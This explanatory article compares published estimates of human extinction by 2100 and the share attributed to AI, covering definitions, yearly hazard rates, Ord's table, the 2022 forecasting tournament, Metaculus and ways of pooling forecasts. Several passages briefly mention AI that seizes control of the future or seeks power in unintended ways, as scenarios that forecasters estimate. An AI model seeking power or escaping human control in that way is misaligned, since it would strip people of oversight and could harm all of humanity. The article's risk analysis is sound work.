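# Estimating the Probability of Human Extinction by 2100 and the Share Due to Artificial Intelligence

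## Fixing the question: what counts as extinction, by when, and what the probability means

Human extinction is the death of all humans. Since the 1990s a small number of philosophers, scientists and forecasters have tried to estimate how likely it is within a century or so, and how much of the danger comes from nature, existing weapons and technologies still under development, above all artificial intelligence (AI). Their estimates differ widely. In an interview for the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance that humanity does not get through the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent months debating such risks. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports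 that about half of the practised forecasters who took part put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent or lower.

Some of that gap is disagreement about the world. The rest arises because Ord and the forecasters answered differently worded questions. Ord's figure covers more than extinction, and his hundred years run to 2120. The headline of a data scientist's article, *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?*, applies his figure to extinction alone and moves the deadline to the end of the century.

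### The outcome

Forecasters need a rule for cases where almost everyone dies but some people survive. The 2022 tournament counted any fall of the world population below 5,000 as extinction, according to an account Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. One team in the tournament noted that uncontacted peoples alone may number about ten thousand, so a plague that killed everyone else would not count as extinction.

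An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The term goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, gives two examples short of extinction. In one, a dictatorship takes control of the whole world and uses advanced technology to keep it permanently, which need not involve any deaths. In the other, the survivors of a nuclear war live at subsistence level and never rebuild.

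Greaves gives other reasons for thinking that extinction is the wrong thing to measure. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so the worry can only be about dying out early. And if our descendants evolve into another species, or other beings with minds as rich as ours replace us, *Homo sapiens* will be extinct but the loss may be small. If AI replaced humans, for example, humans would be extinct, but on Greaves's account this might not be an existential catastrophe if the machines, or whatever they create, went on to live good lives. Most people who give estimates ignore this case and treat extinction as one form of existential catastrophe, so their probability of existential catastrophe should be at least as high as their probability of extinction.

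The wider category is hard to apply in practice because, as Greaves points out, somebody living just after a global takeover could not know whether it was permanent. A headcount is far easier to check, which is a good reason for a forecasting tournament to use one instead.

Global catastrophe is the loosest of the terms. In the 2022 tournament it meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, which today is more than 800 million people. A nuclear war and subsequent famine that killed a billion people in two years would count, but very little in history would. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the Black Death and Genghis Khan's armies each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades, so neither would count. Other writers use a much lower threshold. One proposal, according to the review *Extinction of the human species*, is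 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The Second World War easily meets that definition, though it killed far less than a tenth of humanity.

How much does the choice matter? An old and rough survey makes it easy to see. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked people at an Oxford conference for the chance that various causes would kill at least a million people, at least a billion people, or everyone, before 2100. These were some of the median answers:

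| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

From the first column to the last, the figure for natural pandemics falls by a factor of 1,200, and the figure for AI only by half. Respondents seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone, while a natural disease that deadly almost certainly would not. The survey was informal, and its report told readers to take the results with a grain of salt. The medians also leave out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so they may be too high.

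The ranking of causes also depends on the outcome in the better-run tournament of 2022. The superforecasters (the practised forecasters mentioned above) thought nuclear weapons about twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2100, at 4 percent against 2.13 percent. For extinction the order reversed, with Hadshar reporting their estimates as 0.38 percent for AI and 0.074 percent for nuclear weapons. So whether AI is the largest risk, and what share of the total it accounts for, depends on which outcome is being estimated.

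### The deadline

The raw percentages in different estimates are not comparable because the estimates cover different periods, and a longer period gives more time for extinction to happen. At the end of 2026, "by 2100" means the next 74 years, but it meant the next 92 when Sandberg and Bostrom ran their survey. Ord's "next hundred years" started in 2020, and other authors have chosen periods as long as five centuries.

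The usual remedy is to turn each figure into a yearly one. The chance of extinction in a given year, provided humanity has survived until then, is the hazard rate. Call it *h*, and assume for now that it never changes. To survive *n* years humanity has to survive each one in turn, so the chance of getting through the whole period is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *n* times. If *p* is the total chance of extinction over the period, then

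1 − *p* = (1 − *h*)^*n*, and therefore *h* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*).

A 15 percent chance of extinction over 74 years is equivalent to a constant yearly risk of about 0.22 percent, or roughly 1 in 450. The chance of surviving the whole period is 0.85, the 74th root of 0.85 is about 0.9978, and the yearly risk is 1 − 0.9978. Dividing 15 by 74 gives 0.20 percent, which is close enough for most purposes, but the error grows with the total risk. For a 50 percent risk over 97 years, division gives 0.52 percent a year, and the correct answer is 0.71 percent.

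The formula can also convert an annual probability *h* into a probability over *n* years, with *p* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year when calculating how much weight to give future generations. Over a century that compounds to 9.5 percent, which people have quoted as if it were a finding. Michael Aird (2020) left the figure out of his database of existential risk estimates because it was never meant as an estimate.

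Aird's database applies the same conversion to the figures it does list. Ord's 17 percent over 100 years becomes 0.19 percent a year, and the 2008 survey's 19 percent over 92 years becomes 0.23 percent. The philosopher John Leslie's 30 percent is the highest of the three, but it covers five centuries, so it becomes only 0.07 percent a year. At these constant rates, the probability over the 74 years that remain until 2100 is about 13 percent using Ord's estimate and about 16 percent using the survey's.

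All of this assumes that the risk is the same every year, which few people believe about AI. The superforecasters' median for extinction by AI was 0.0001 percent by 2030, 0.03 percent by 2050 and 0.38 percent by 2100. Subtracting one median from another is crude, but it implies a yearly risk several hundred times higher after 2050 than in the 2020s. An average rate is therefore useful for comparing two forecasts but not for estimating the risk next year. The effect of a later deadline also depends on the cause. Extending it twenty years past 2100 adds a quarter to the risk from asteroids, which strike at a roughly steady rate. It adds almost nothing to the risk from AI if that risk is concentrated in the decade when machines first overtake people and that decade falls before 2100.

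### What the probability means

The most familiar kind of probability is a frequency. A die rolled many times lands on three about one time in six. A weather forecaster's "1 in 6" chance of rain is accurate if it rains on about a sixth of the days given that forecast. Extinction has no such frequency, because it can happen only once and nobody would be left to record it.

The probability of extinction is a degree of belief, or credence, based on how strongly the evidence available now supports the claim that extinction will happen. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) describes it as roughly the credence an ideally reasonable observer would hold. Bostrom's example is a cave that may contain a hungry lion. The lion is either there or not, and no frequency is involved, but a person who cannot tell is right to call the cave unsafe. Before the first atomic bomb test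 in 1945, some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. We now know that physics rules this out, but Bostrom still counts the test as a risk because the people deciding whether to go ahead had to act on what they knew.

A credence has to include doubt about one's own reasoning, which can change the number a great deal. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation contains a fatal mistake, in which case the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a mistake then adds a one in a million chance of disaster, a thousand times the calculated figure. Bostrom argues that most of the risk from poorly understood dangers may come from the possibility that the reassuring analysis is wrong. The same reasoning is a reason never to answer zero, although five of the 157 tournament forecasts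 of extinction examined by Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, were zero.

*Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* distinguishes calibration, whether the probabilities are correct, from discrimination, whether more likely events are ranked above less likely ones. It argues that calibration can't be established without observations, and so treats Ord's figures as a subjective ranking. It is right about calibration, but a ranking alone is too weak for the way people use these numbers. If every one of Ord's figures were a thousand times smaller, the ranking would be the same, but the case for spending money on these risks would be weaker. Ord claims more than a ranking but less than exact values. In a caveat quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he asks readers to take from his numbers only "the right order of magnitude".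 If that allows a factor of three either way, 1 in 6 stands for anything from about 5 to 50 percent.

That is still precise enough to guide some decisions. People use these credences to judge how much effort to put into preventing extinction and which cause to work on first. A low figure alone does not settle either question. For example, the superforecasters gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing extinction but also gave it the largest share of a hypothetical extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk.

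### Whose belief it is

A credence is someone's degree of belief, and recent figures come mostly from domain experts and superforecasters. Domain experts study one of the risks professionally. Those in the tournament typically worked in university departments, research laboratories or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record in scored forecasting tournaments, where questions usually resolve within about two years.

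Being a superforecaster or a domain expert doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts about 2100. The superforecasters' record covers short-range questions, largely about politics and economics. The experts know their subjects, but they were volunteers, and about 42 percent of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated extinction as a priority. The "domain expert" figure for extinction by AI is also the median of only 29 people's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

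A group's answers can be summarized by their median or their mean. The median is the middle answer when they are put in order. The mean is their sum divided by their number, so a few very high answers can pull it up. In July 2019 the forecasting website Metaculus had a question on whether there would be no living humans on Earth on 1 January 2100. Aird records a median answer of 1 percent and a mean of 8 percent, from the same people on the same day.

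A figure for extinction risk is usable only if whoever quotes it can also state:

- the outcome, with its threshold: everyone dead, fewer than 5,000 people left, a permanent loss of potential, or a given number of deaths within a given time;
- the last year it covers, and the date on which the forecaster gave it;
- the cause, and where that cause stops (a figure for AI that escapes human control may leave out people who use AI to make a weapon);
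- who answered, how many of them there were, and how they came to be asked;
- whether the number is a median, a mean, some other combination, or one person's own judgement.

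## Collecting the published totals and their splits by cause

Few people have estimated the total probability of human extinction and then divided it among causes. The four most quoted lists are the 2008 Oxford questionnaire (19 percent in total), the table in Ord's *The Precipice* (1 in 6), the results of the 2022 tournament (1 percent from superforecasters and 6 percent from experts), and a set of running forecasts on Metaculus (a little under 4 percent). How far to trust each total depends largely on the method behind it.

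### A questionnaire and a book

Sandberg and Bostrom circulated their questionnaire at a four-day conference on global catastrophic risk in July 2008. The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19 percent. Superintelligent AI and weapons made with molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) had the highest medians of any individual cause, at 5 percent each. The median was 4 percent for all wars together, 0.5 percent for the biggest nanotechnology accident, and 0.03 percent for nuclear terrorism, the lowest on the list.

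If nuclear war is counted only once, as part of all wars, these causes and the pandemics add up to about 16.6 percent. That leaves a bit over 2 percentage points for the many risks the questionnaire left out. It had no separate questions on climate change, asteroids or a totalitarian world government, though respondents wrote in all three when invited to name other risks.

Sandberg and Bostrom warned about two biases. Unpacking bias is the tendency to give an event a higher probability when somebody has spelled out the separate ways it could happen. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging things likely because they come easily to mind, as catastrophes do at a conference about them. The report doesn't give the number of respondents, but *Database of existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020) cites a later review that puts it at 13. (MichaelA is the name Aird uses on the forum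 where he announced his database.) If that is right, the well-known 19 percent estimate is the median of only 13 answers. The same post quotes two biosecurity researchers, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who thought the estimates were probably unreliable because the survey didn't account for who chose to respond and nobody had checked the respondents' calibration beforehand.

People kept citing the survey anyway, because for a dozen years there was little else to cite. MichaelA believes it contributed to his career change, and he predicted in 2020 that Ord's table would be cited and influence people in the same way.

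That table is one person's judgement, which he argues for in a book. Ord put AI at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, unforeseen human-made risks at another 1 in 30, and other human-made risks at 1 in 50. He gave nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage 1 in 1,000 each. He put natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000 and all other natural causes together at the same figure, nearly all of it from supervolcanoes (he put asteroids and comets at one in a million). The rows add up to 19 percent, while his stated total is about 17 percent, a gap no larger than one should expect from such coarse rounding.

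Two of the larger rows are catch-alls. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists the "other" human-made risks as dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. These five risks share 2 percent, so at least one must have 0.4 percent or more, four times what Ord gave nuclear war, but he doesn't say which. The row for unforeseen risks is even larger, and by its nature there is no evidence about any particular risk in it.

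The AI row has a different problem, an unclear scope. Most of Ord's discussion is about an AI system that seizes control of the future. He also mentions a slow handover of power to machines and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems, but he never makes clear whether the 1 in 10 includes them. If it doesn't, his figure for AI in the broad sense is higher than 1 in 10.

Ord writes in the table's caption that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* considers that too confident for a subject like this, where being wrong by a factor of 10 or 50 seems quite possible. The objection is stronger for overestimates, since an estimate of 1 in 10 could easily be a hundred times too high but is at most ten times too low.

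Has he changed his mind? Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, went back over four of the biggest risks and gave no new numbers. He said that he had usually rounded the originals to the nearest factor of ten, and that none of the risks had moved that far. He did give directions:

- **Climate change: down.** Emissions have moved away from the worst of the standard scenarios. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has also narrowed its likely range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, and much of the danger was in the hot end of the old range.
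- **Nuclear war: up.** Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States was two years from expiry, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 percent of the money for work on nuclear peace, had pulled out.
- **Pandemics: mixed.** Covid exposed weak institutions, but several vaccines arrived within a year, when the previous record was ten. AI might help malicious people make pathogens.
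- **AI: mixed.** Companies were racing each other and governments had begun to pay attention. Ord took some comfort from the fact that language models learn a great deal about human values from text and are not agents by nature.

Part of that comfort has worn thin since, because developers now routinely build agents out of language models, as Ord thought they might.

### A tournament

The 2022 tournament was meant to improve on this. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said that he had found one quickly answered conference survey and a few scattered reports in the earlier literature. Their definitions of AI risk ranged from people being annoyed by AI to AI killing everyone. His team spent about six months on wording, and some of its definitions were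 three pages long.

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, says the organisers recruited the superforecasters through Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, and the experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. Recruiting through existential risk organisations tilts the sample, and Williams expects the biorisk experts to be more worried than, say, people at a global health security conference.

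Forecasting ran from June to the end of October, in four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams and asked them to revise their forecasts. Next they merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to debate each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Everyone had to answer the main questions on extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, and explain their reasoning, which produced more than five million words. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be scored in time to award prizes, the organisers based part of the prize money on how well people predicted each other's answers.

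The organisers asked about natural and engineered pathogens only in private surveys before and after the tournament, with no debate and no written reasons, because a detailed discussion of how a disease might kill everyone could suggest methods to an attacker. Only 7 of the 14 biorisk experts completed the later survey. Their median probability of extinction by disease was 1.01 percent, almost all of it from engineered pathogens. The superforecasters' median was 0.012 percent.

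The other results for extinction by 2100 follow the same pattern, with smaller gaps. For all causes together, the medians were 6 percent for the experts and 1 percent for the superforecasters. AI specialists gave AI 3 percent, about eight times the superforecasters' figure. The nuclear specialists, only about ten people, gave nuclear war 0.55 percent, about seven times the superforecasters' figure. On natural causes other than disease, such as asteroids, the two groups agreed almost exactly, at about 0.004 percent. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this was one of his favourite findings. If specialists simply couldn't handle small probabilities, or worried too much about everything, they should have given higher figures here too. They disagreed with the superforecasters on risks that had no long record to consult.

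The experts and superforecasters differed less on global catastrophe, with median estimates of 20 percent and 9 percent. The superforecasters put natural pathogens at 1 percent and engineered pathogens at 0.8 percent, both below nuclear war and AI. Hadshar reports that the AI specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12 percent.

The superforecasters' four named causes come to 0.47 percent by 2100, less than half of their 1 percent total. The gap is proportionally larger for 2050, when AI, nuclear war and natural causes other than disease come to 0.04 percent, against a total of 0.3 percent. Some of the difference may be an allowance for causes the tournament had no extinction question on, such as climate change, nanotechnology or something unforeseen. Some of it arises because the figures are medians, which need not add up. Suppose one forecaster puts 1 percent on AI and nothing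 on any other cause, another does the same with nuclear war and a third with disease. Each forecaster is consistent, but the median for every cause is zero and the median total is 1 percent. Subtracting the named causes from the total therefore doesn't give the risk from unknown causes.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that neither side substantially changed the other's views in four months of debate, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave high figures for AI tended to give high figures for disease and nuclear weapons, which suggests that the tournament partly measured how fragile people think the world is.

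Critics have offered several reasons to discount the results. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, wrote that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the people he dealt with, though he saw only a fraction of the 169. He also thought participants should have spent most of their time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might pass human ability, instead of trying to persuade each other on 59 questions. By his account, many superforecasters saw the recent progress in AI as another round of hype. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement put the dropout rate at 51 percent for the experts and 19 percent for the superforecasters, and argued that experts willing to stay for months of debate about the end of the world are probably unusual.

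The tournament's estimates may also depend on how the question was asked. In a survey of the general public that the institute ran alongside the tournament, asking for the chance of extinction as odds (1 in so many) instead of a percentage lowered the answers by about six orders of magnitude. One of the institute's staff replied in the same discussion that this probably affected the tournament's participants less, since most of the experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That seems right, but an effect smaller than a factor of a million could still be large, and nobody had tested how large it was among the participants.

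Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Superforecasters had predicted that the largest AI training run by 2024 would cost $35 million, but Astral Codex Ten cites a leaked figure of $63 million for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. In May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to revise their forecasts, and they mostly didn't. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* has since reported no correlation between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so we can't use the early misses to decide which group to believe about 2100.

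### A forecasting website

Metaculus takes forecasts from anyone who signs up and lets them revise at any time. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (Tamay, 2021) collects forecasts on a series of questions that Tamay wrote for the site in 2018. The questions define a catastrophe much as the tournament did. For near-extinction, the population must also fall by at least 95 percent within 25 years. A 95 percent fall today would leave about 400 million people alive, roughly 80,000 times the tournament's threshold of 5,000.

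The site weights each person's forecast by their record on resolved questions. The weighted forecast for near-extinction through AI by 2100 rose from 1.56 percent in June 2022 to 3.39 percent on 24 September 2023, when Tamay last updated the list. Over the same period, the forecasts for biotechnology and nuclear war stayed at 0.07 and 0.06 percent. The forecast for nanotechnology fell from 0.06 to 0.01 percent, and the one for climate change (with attempts to engineer the climate) fell from 0.01 percent to a figure that rounds to zero. The forecast for "other risks" was 0.13 percent.

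Tamay's text gives about a 17 percent chance of catastrophe and a 1.9 percent chance of near-extinction, assuming the causes are independent. But on the same assumption, the September 2023 figures combine to about 12 percent for catastrophe and 3.7 percent for near-extinction. The 1.9 percent total matches the June 2022 list, and the 17 percent total seems to be even older.

Metaculus also asks whether a tenth of humanity will die within a five-year period by 2100, from any cause. Astral Codex Ten reports that this forecast stood at 30 percent in summer 2022 and 38 percent a year later, about three times the sum of the separate causes in Tamay's list. For an AI catastrophe alone, the blog reports a rise from 6 to 15 percent, while the list shows a rise from 3.06 to 6.16 percent. The most likely explanation is that the site showed visitors an unweighted community forecast, while the list uses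 the weighted one. A Metaculus staff member commented under Tamay's post that the weighted forecast for the any-cause question was the lower of the two. Different people also answer different questions, so the mismatch between the any-cause forecast and the sum of the separate causes may go unnoticed.

The usual complaint about Metaculus concerns its incentives. The site awards points for accuracy, and one user remarked, half joking, that the best strategy is to give extinction the lowest possible probability, because nobody will be around to lose points if it happens. Another user answered that this would only help a forecaster who is alive in 2100 and still cares about the points, and only if the site still exists. He put the chance of all that at about 1 in 10,000. Even a slight wish to be right would therefore outweigh the incentive, though it is hard to know how many users have that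 wish.

### The estimates by cause

The table below compares the four lists, with separate columns for the tournament's two groups. All figures are percentages, and a dash means the list has no figure for that cause.

| | 2008 survey | Ord, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Experts, 2022 | Metaculus, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What counts** | Extinction | Existential catastrophe, including permanent collapse or dystopia | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Population down by at least 95% |
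| **Deadline** | 2100 | 2120 | 2100 | 2100 | 2100 |
| **All causes** | 19 | 17 | 1 | 6 | 3.7 (causes combined) |
| AI | 5 ("superintelligent") | 10 ("unaligned") | 0.38 | 3 | 3.39 |
| Engineered pandemics | 2 (biggest one only) | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.07 (all biotechnology) |
| Natural pandemics | 0.05 (biggest one only) | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 | – |
| Nuclear war | 1 | 0.1 | 0.074 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| All wars, nuclear included | 4 | – | – | – | – |
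| Nanotechnology | 5 (weapons), 0.5 (accident) | Part of "other" | – | – | 0.01 |
| Climate change | – | 0.1 | – | – | 0.00 (with geo-engineering) |
| Other environmental damage | – | 0.1 | – | – | – |
| Natural causes except disease | – | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.004 | – |
| Other human-made risks | – | 2 | – | – | 0.13 (any other risk) |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | – | 3.3 | – | – | Part of "other" |

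Ord's estimates are the most pessimistic in the table only for some causes. On nuclear war he is close to the superforecasters and Metaculus, and well below the nuclear specialists, even though his definition is wider than theirs. Without AI, engineered pandemics and his two catch-all rows, his total falls from 17 percent to about 0.3 percent, which is less than the superforecasters' total. Nearly all of the difference between his 1 in 6 and the superforecasters' 1 in 100 comes from technologies that were immature or did not exist when he wrote.

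Ord and the superforecasters also disagree more about biology than about AI. His figure for AI is 26 times theirs, but his figure for engineered pandemics is over 300 times theirs. His wider definition explains some of this, but probably not most of it. It includes a plague that ended civilisation for good, however many people survived. The Metaculus question also counts catastrophes that leave as many as 400 million survivors, yet its forecast for biotechnology is only 0.07 percent, even though its forecast for AI is nine times the superforecasters' figure.

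Ord and the superforecasters disagree about the ratios between risks as well as their overall level, although Hadshar suggests that they differ only in level. Their ratios of nuclear war to natural causes are fairly close, at 10 for Ord and about 17 for the superforecasters. But Ord rates AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters rate it 5 times as dangerous. They also rank nuclear war and engineered pandemics in opposite orders, with Ord considering an engineered pandemic 33 times more dangerous and the superforecasters considering nuclear war seven times more dangerous. Someone deciding which risk to work on would therefore reach different conclusions from the two lists, even after rescaling one to match the other.

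Nanotechnology weapons have fallen furthest, from a tie for first place in 2008 to near absence from the Metaculus list. Part of the fall is due to a change of respondents, and part may be fashion, since experts' attention has moved to AI. The AI estimates may also depend on who is asked and what is in fashion, but the comparison is limited because nanotechnology of the feared kind never arrived, whereas AI has advanced faster than most of these forecasters expected.

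Other published lists give lower estimates. Aird's database includes a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, in which Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong estimated the chance over a century that everyone would die or that civilisation would collapse and never recover. They put nuclear war at 0.005 percent, climate change and nanotechnology at 0.01 percent each, and asteroids at 0.00013 percent. For AI they gave only a range of 0 to 10 percent. James Fodor, replying to Ord in 2020, put unaligned AI at 0.05 percent and extinction by engineered pandemic at 0.0002 percent. He asked readers not to take these figures very seriously and said he offered them to show how far he disagreed with Ord.

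The estimates of 19 percent and 17 percent do little, if anything, to confirm each other. Aird cautions that the people behind these numbers had often seen one another's estimates and talked at length. Ord worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which published the 2008 survey.

### Figures of about 15 percent

Writers use several other numbers in this range interchangeably, and some of them concern AI alone. Hadshar lists one of about 14 percent, derived from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. It is the product of four probabilities (65, 80, 40 and 65 percent) and gives the chance that by 2070 AI systems will seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage. Carlsmith's figure for existential catastrophe by the same date was 5 percent. Another figure for AI alone, about 16 percent, is the mean answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers,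 where the median was 5 percent.

| Figure | Chance of what | Deadline | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Power-seeking AI does over $1 trillion of damage | 2070 | Carlsmith |
| 15% | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | Metaculus, 2023 |
| 16% | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | None | Mean of AI researchers, 2023 |
| 17% (1 in 6) | Existential catastrophe from any cause | 2120 | Ord |
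| 17% | At least a tenth of humanity dies within five years, from any listed cause | 2100 | Older Metaculus forecasts, combined |
| 18% | A mixture of outcomes | One century | Average of eight published estimates |
| 19% | Extinction from any cause | 2100 | Median at the 2008 conference |

Only the last row gives a probability of human extinction from all causes by 2100, and that estimate may be based on 13 people.

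The 18 percent is the mean of eight estimates in Aird's database, which he converted to a common period of a century. Two of the eight are Ord's and the 2008 survey's, so the mean can't count as separate support for either. The highest, 51 percent, comes from the astronomer Martin Rees, who in 2003 gave our present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century, though people could outlive that civilisation. Two more, at 18 and 30 percent, extend yearly rates from works that use the doomsday argument, which infers how long humanity will last from where we seem to stand in its history. The lowest, at just over 1 percent, are the 2019 Metaculus median and the philosopher William MacAskill's figure for existential risk this century. The eighth, John Leslie's, comes to 7 percent a century. Only Ord and the conference audience surveyed in 2008 gave a total and also split it by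 cause.

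## Pooling many answers into one number

Pooling combines a group's estimates of extinction risk into one number. The usual methods are the mean and the median, though some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. The choice hardly matters when people roughly agree, but estimates of extinction risk often differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and then different methods can produce very different results from the same answers.

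### Three averages of the same answers

If five people put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 5, 10 and 60 percent, the mean of their answers is 15.2 percent and the median is 5 percent.

The geometric mean of odds is calculated by first converting each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which is the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For example, 60 percent becomes 0.6/0.4, or 3/2, and 5 percent becomes 1/19. The geometric mean *G* is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* odds, and the pooled probability is *G*/(1 + *G*). The five odds here are 1/999, 1/99, 1/19, 1/9 and 3/2, so *G* is about 0.039 and the pooled probability is about 3.7 percent.

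If one of the five people is right and you have no idea which, the laws of probability give you the mean. The mean is also the natural number for calculating expected deaths. And if each person's figures for separate causes sum to their total, the group's means do too. That isn't true of medians, as the 2022 tournament showed, or of geometric means. But the person at 60 percent supplies 12 of the mean's 15.2 percentage points. If that person misread the question, most of the pooled figure is a mistake.

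The median barely reacts to a few extreme answers, and it doesn't require anyone to distinguish 0.01 percent from 0.0001 percent. But it ignores nearly all the information in the answers. If the top two respondents raised theirs from 10 and 60 percent to 50 and 99 percent, the median would still be 5 percent.

The geometric mean of odds treats the difference between 0.1 and 1 percent as large, as would anyone who had to pay to prevent the disaster. It also handles new evidence consistently. Suppose some news is twice as likely if the catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. Everyone's odds should then double, and the pooled odds double too, whether people pool before or after hearing the news. The arithmetic mean gives 26 percent if people pool first and then update, but 21 percent if they update first and then pool. The geometric mean handles extreme answers badly, since a single answer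 of zero makes the whole pool zero.

Changing one answer at a time shows what each rule is sensitive to:

| Answers (percent) | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1, 5, 10, 60 | 15.2 | 5 | 3.7 |
| Highest raised to 90 | 21.2 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Middle lowered to 2 | 14.6 | 2 | 3.1 |
| Lowest cut to 0.0001 | 15.2 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Lowest cut to 0 | 15.2 | 5 | 0 |

No rule is best on every row, and nobody can score forecasts of extinction, so there is no record of which rule has worked best on them. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that pooling forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones takes judgement at two steps, fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves.

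### The surveys of AI researchers

The gap between mean and median is just as wide in the best-known survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned people who had published the year before in any of six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. Most of the team worked at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Respondents gave a probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each of them saw one of three versions of the question, assigned at random:

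| Version | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second version describes a narrower event than the first, since people could also use AI to destroy humanity while in control of it. Its probability therefore can't be higher, but both of its averages were. The same thing happened in the 2022 round, so it probably wasn't chance. Naming a mechanism probably raised the estimates by making the outcome easier to imagine. The 100-year limit lowered the mean by less than two points, which suggests that most people who expect a catastrophe from AI expect it within a century.

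The first version also shows why the geometric mean of odds is awkward for a large survey. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk 2026) notes that the answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, with the middle 90 percent of them between 0 and 70. Zero odds multiplied by infinite odds is undefined, so an analyst has to replace the extreme answers first. If one respondent in twenty answered zero, replacing those zeros with 0.0001 percent instead of 0.1 percent would cut the pooled odds by nearly 30 percent, and the survey gives no basis for choosing between the two.

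Nearly all the respondents also answered a question that asked them to assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people will exist one day, and to divide 100 percent among the possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5 percent, but the mean was only 9 percent. Having to assign probabilities to good outcomes as well seems to have lowered the highest answers without changing the median. The widely quoted mean of 16 percent therefore depends a good deal on how the researchers asked the question, while the median of 5 percent is less sensitive to it.

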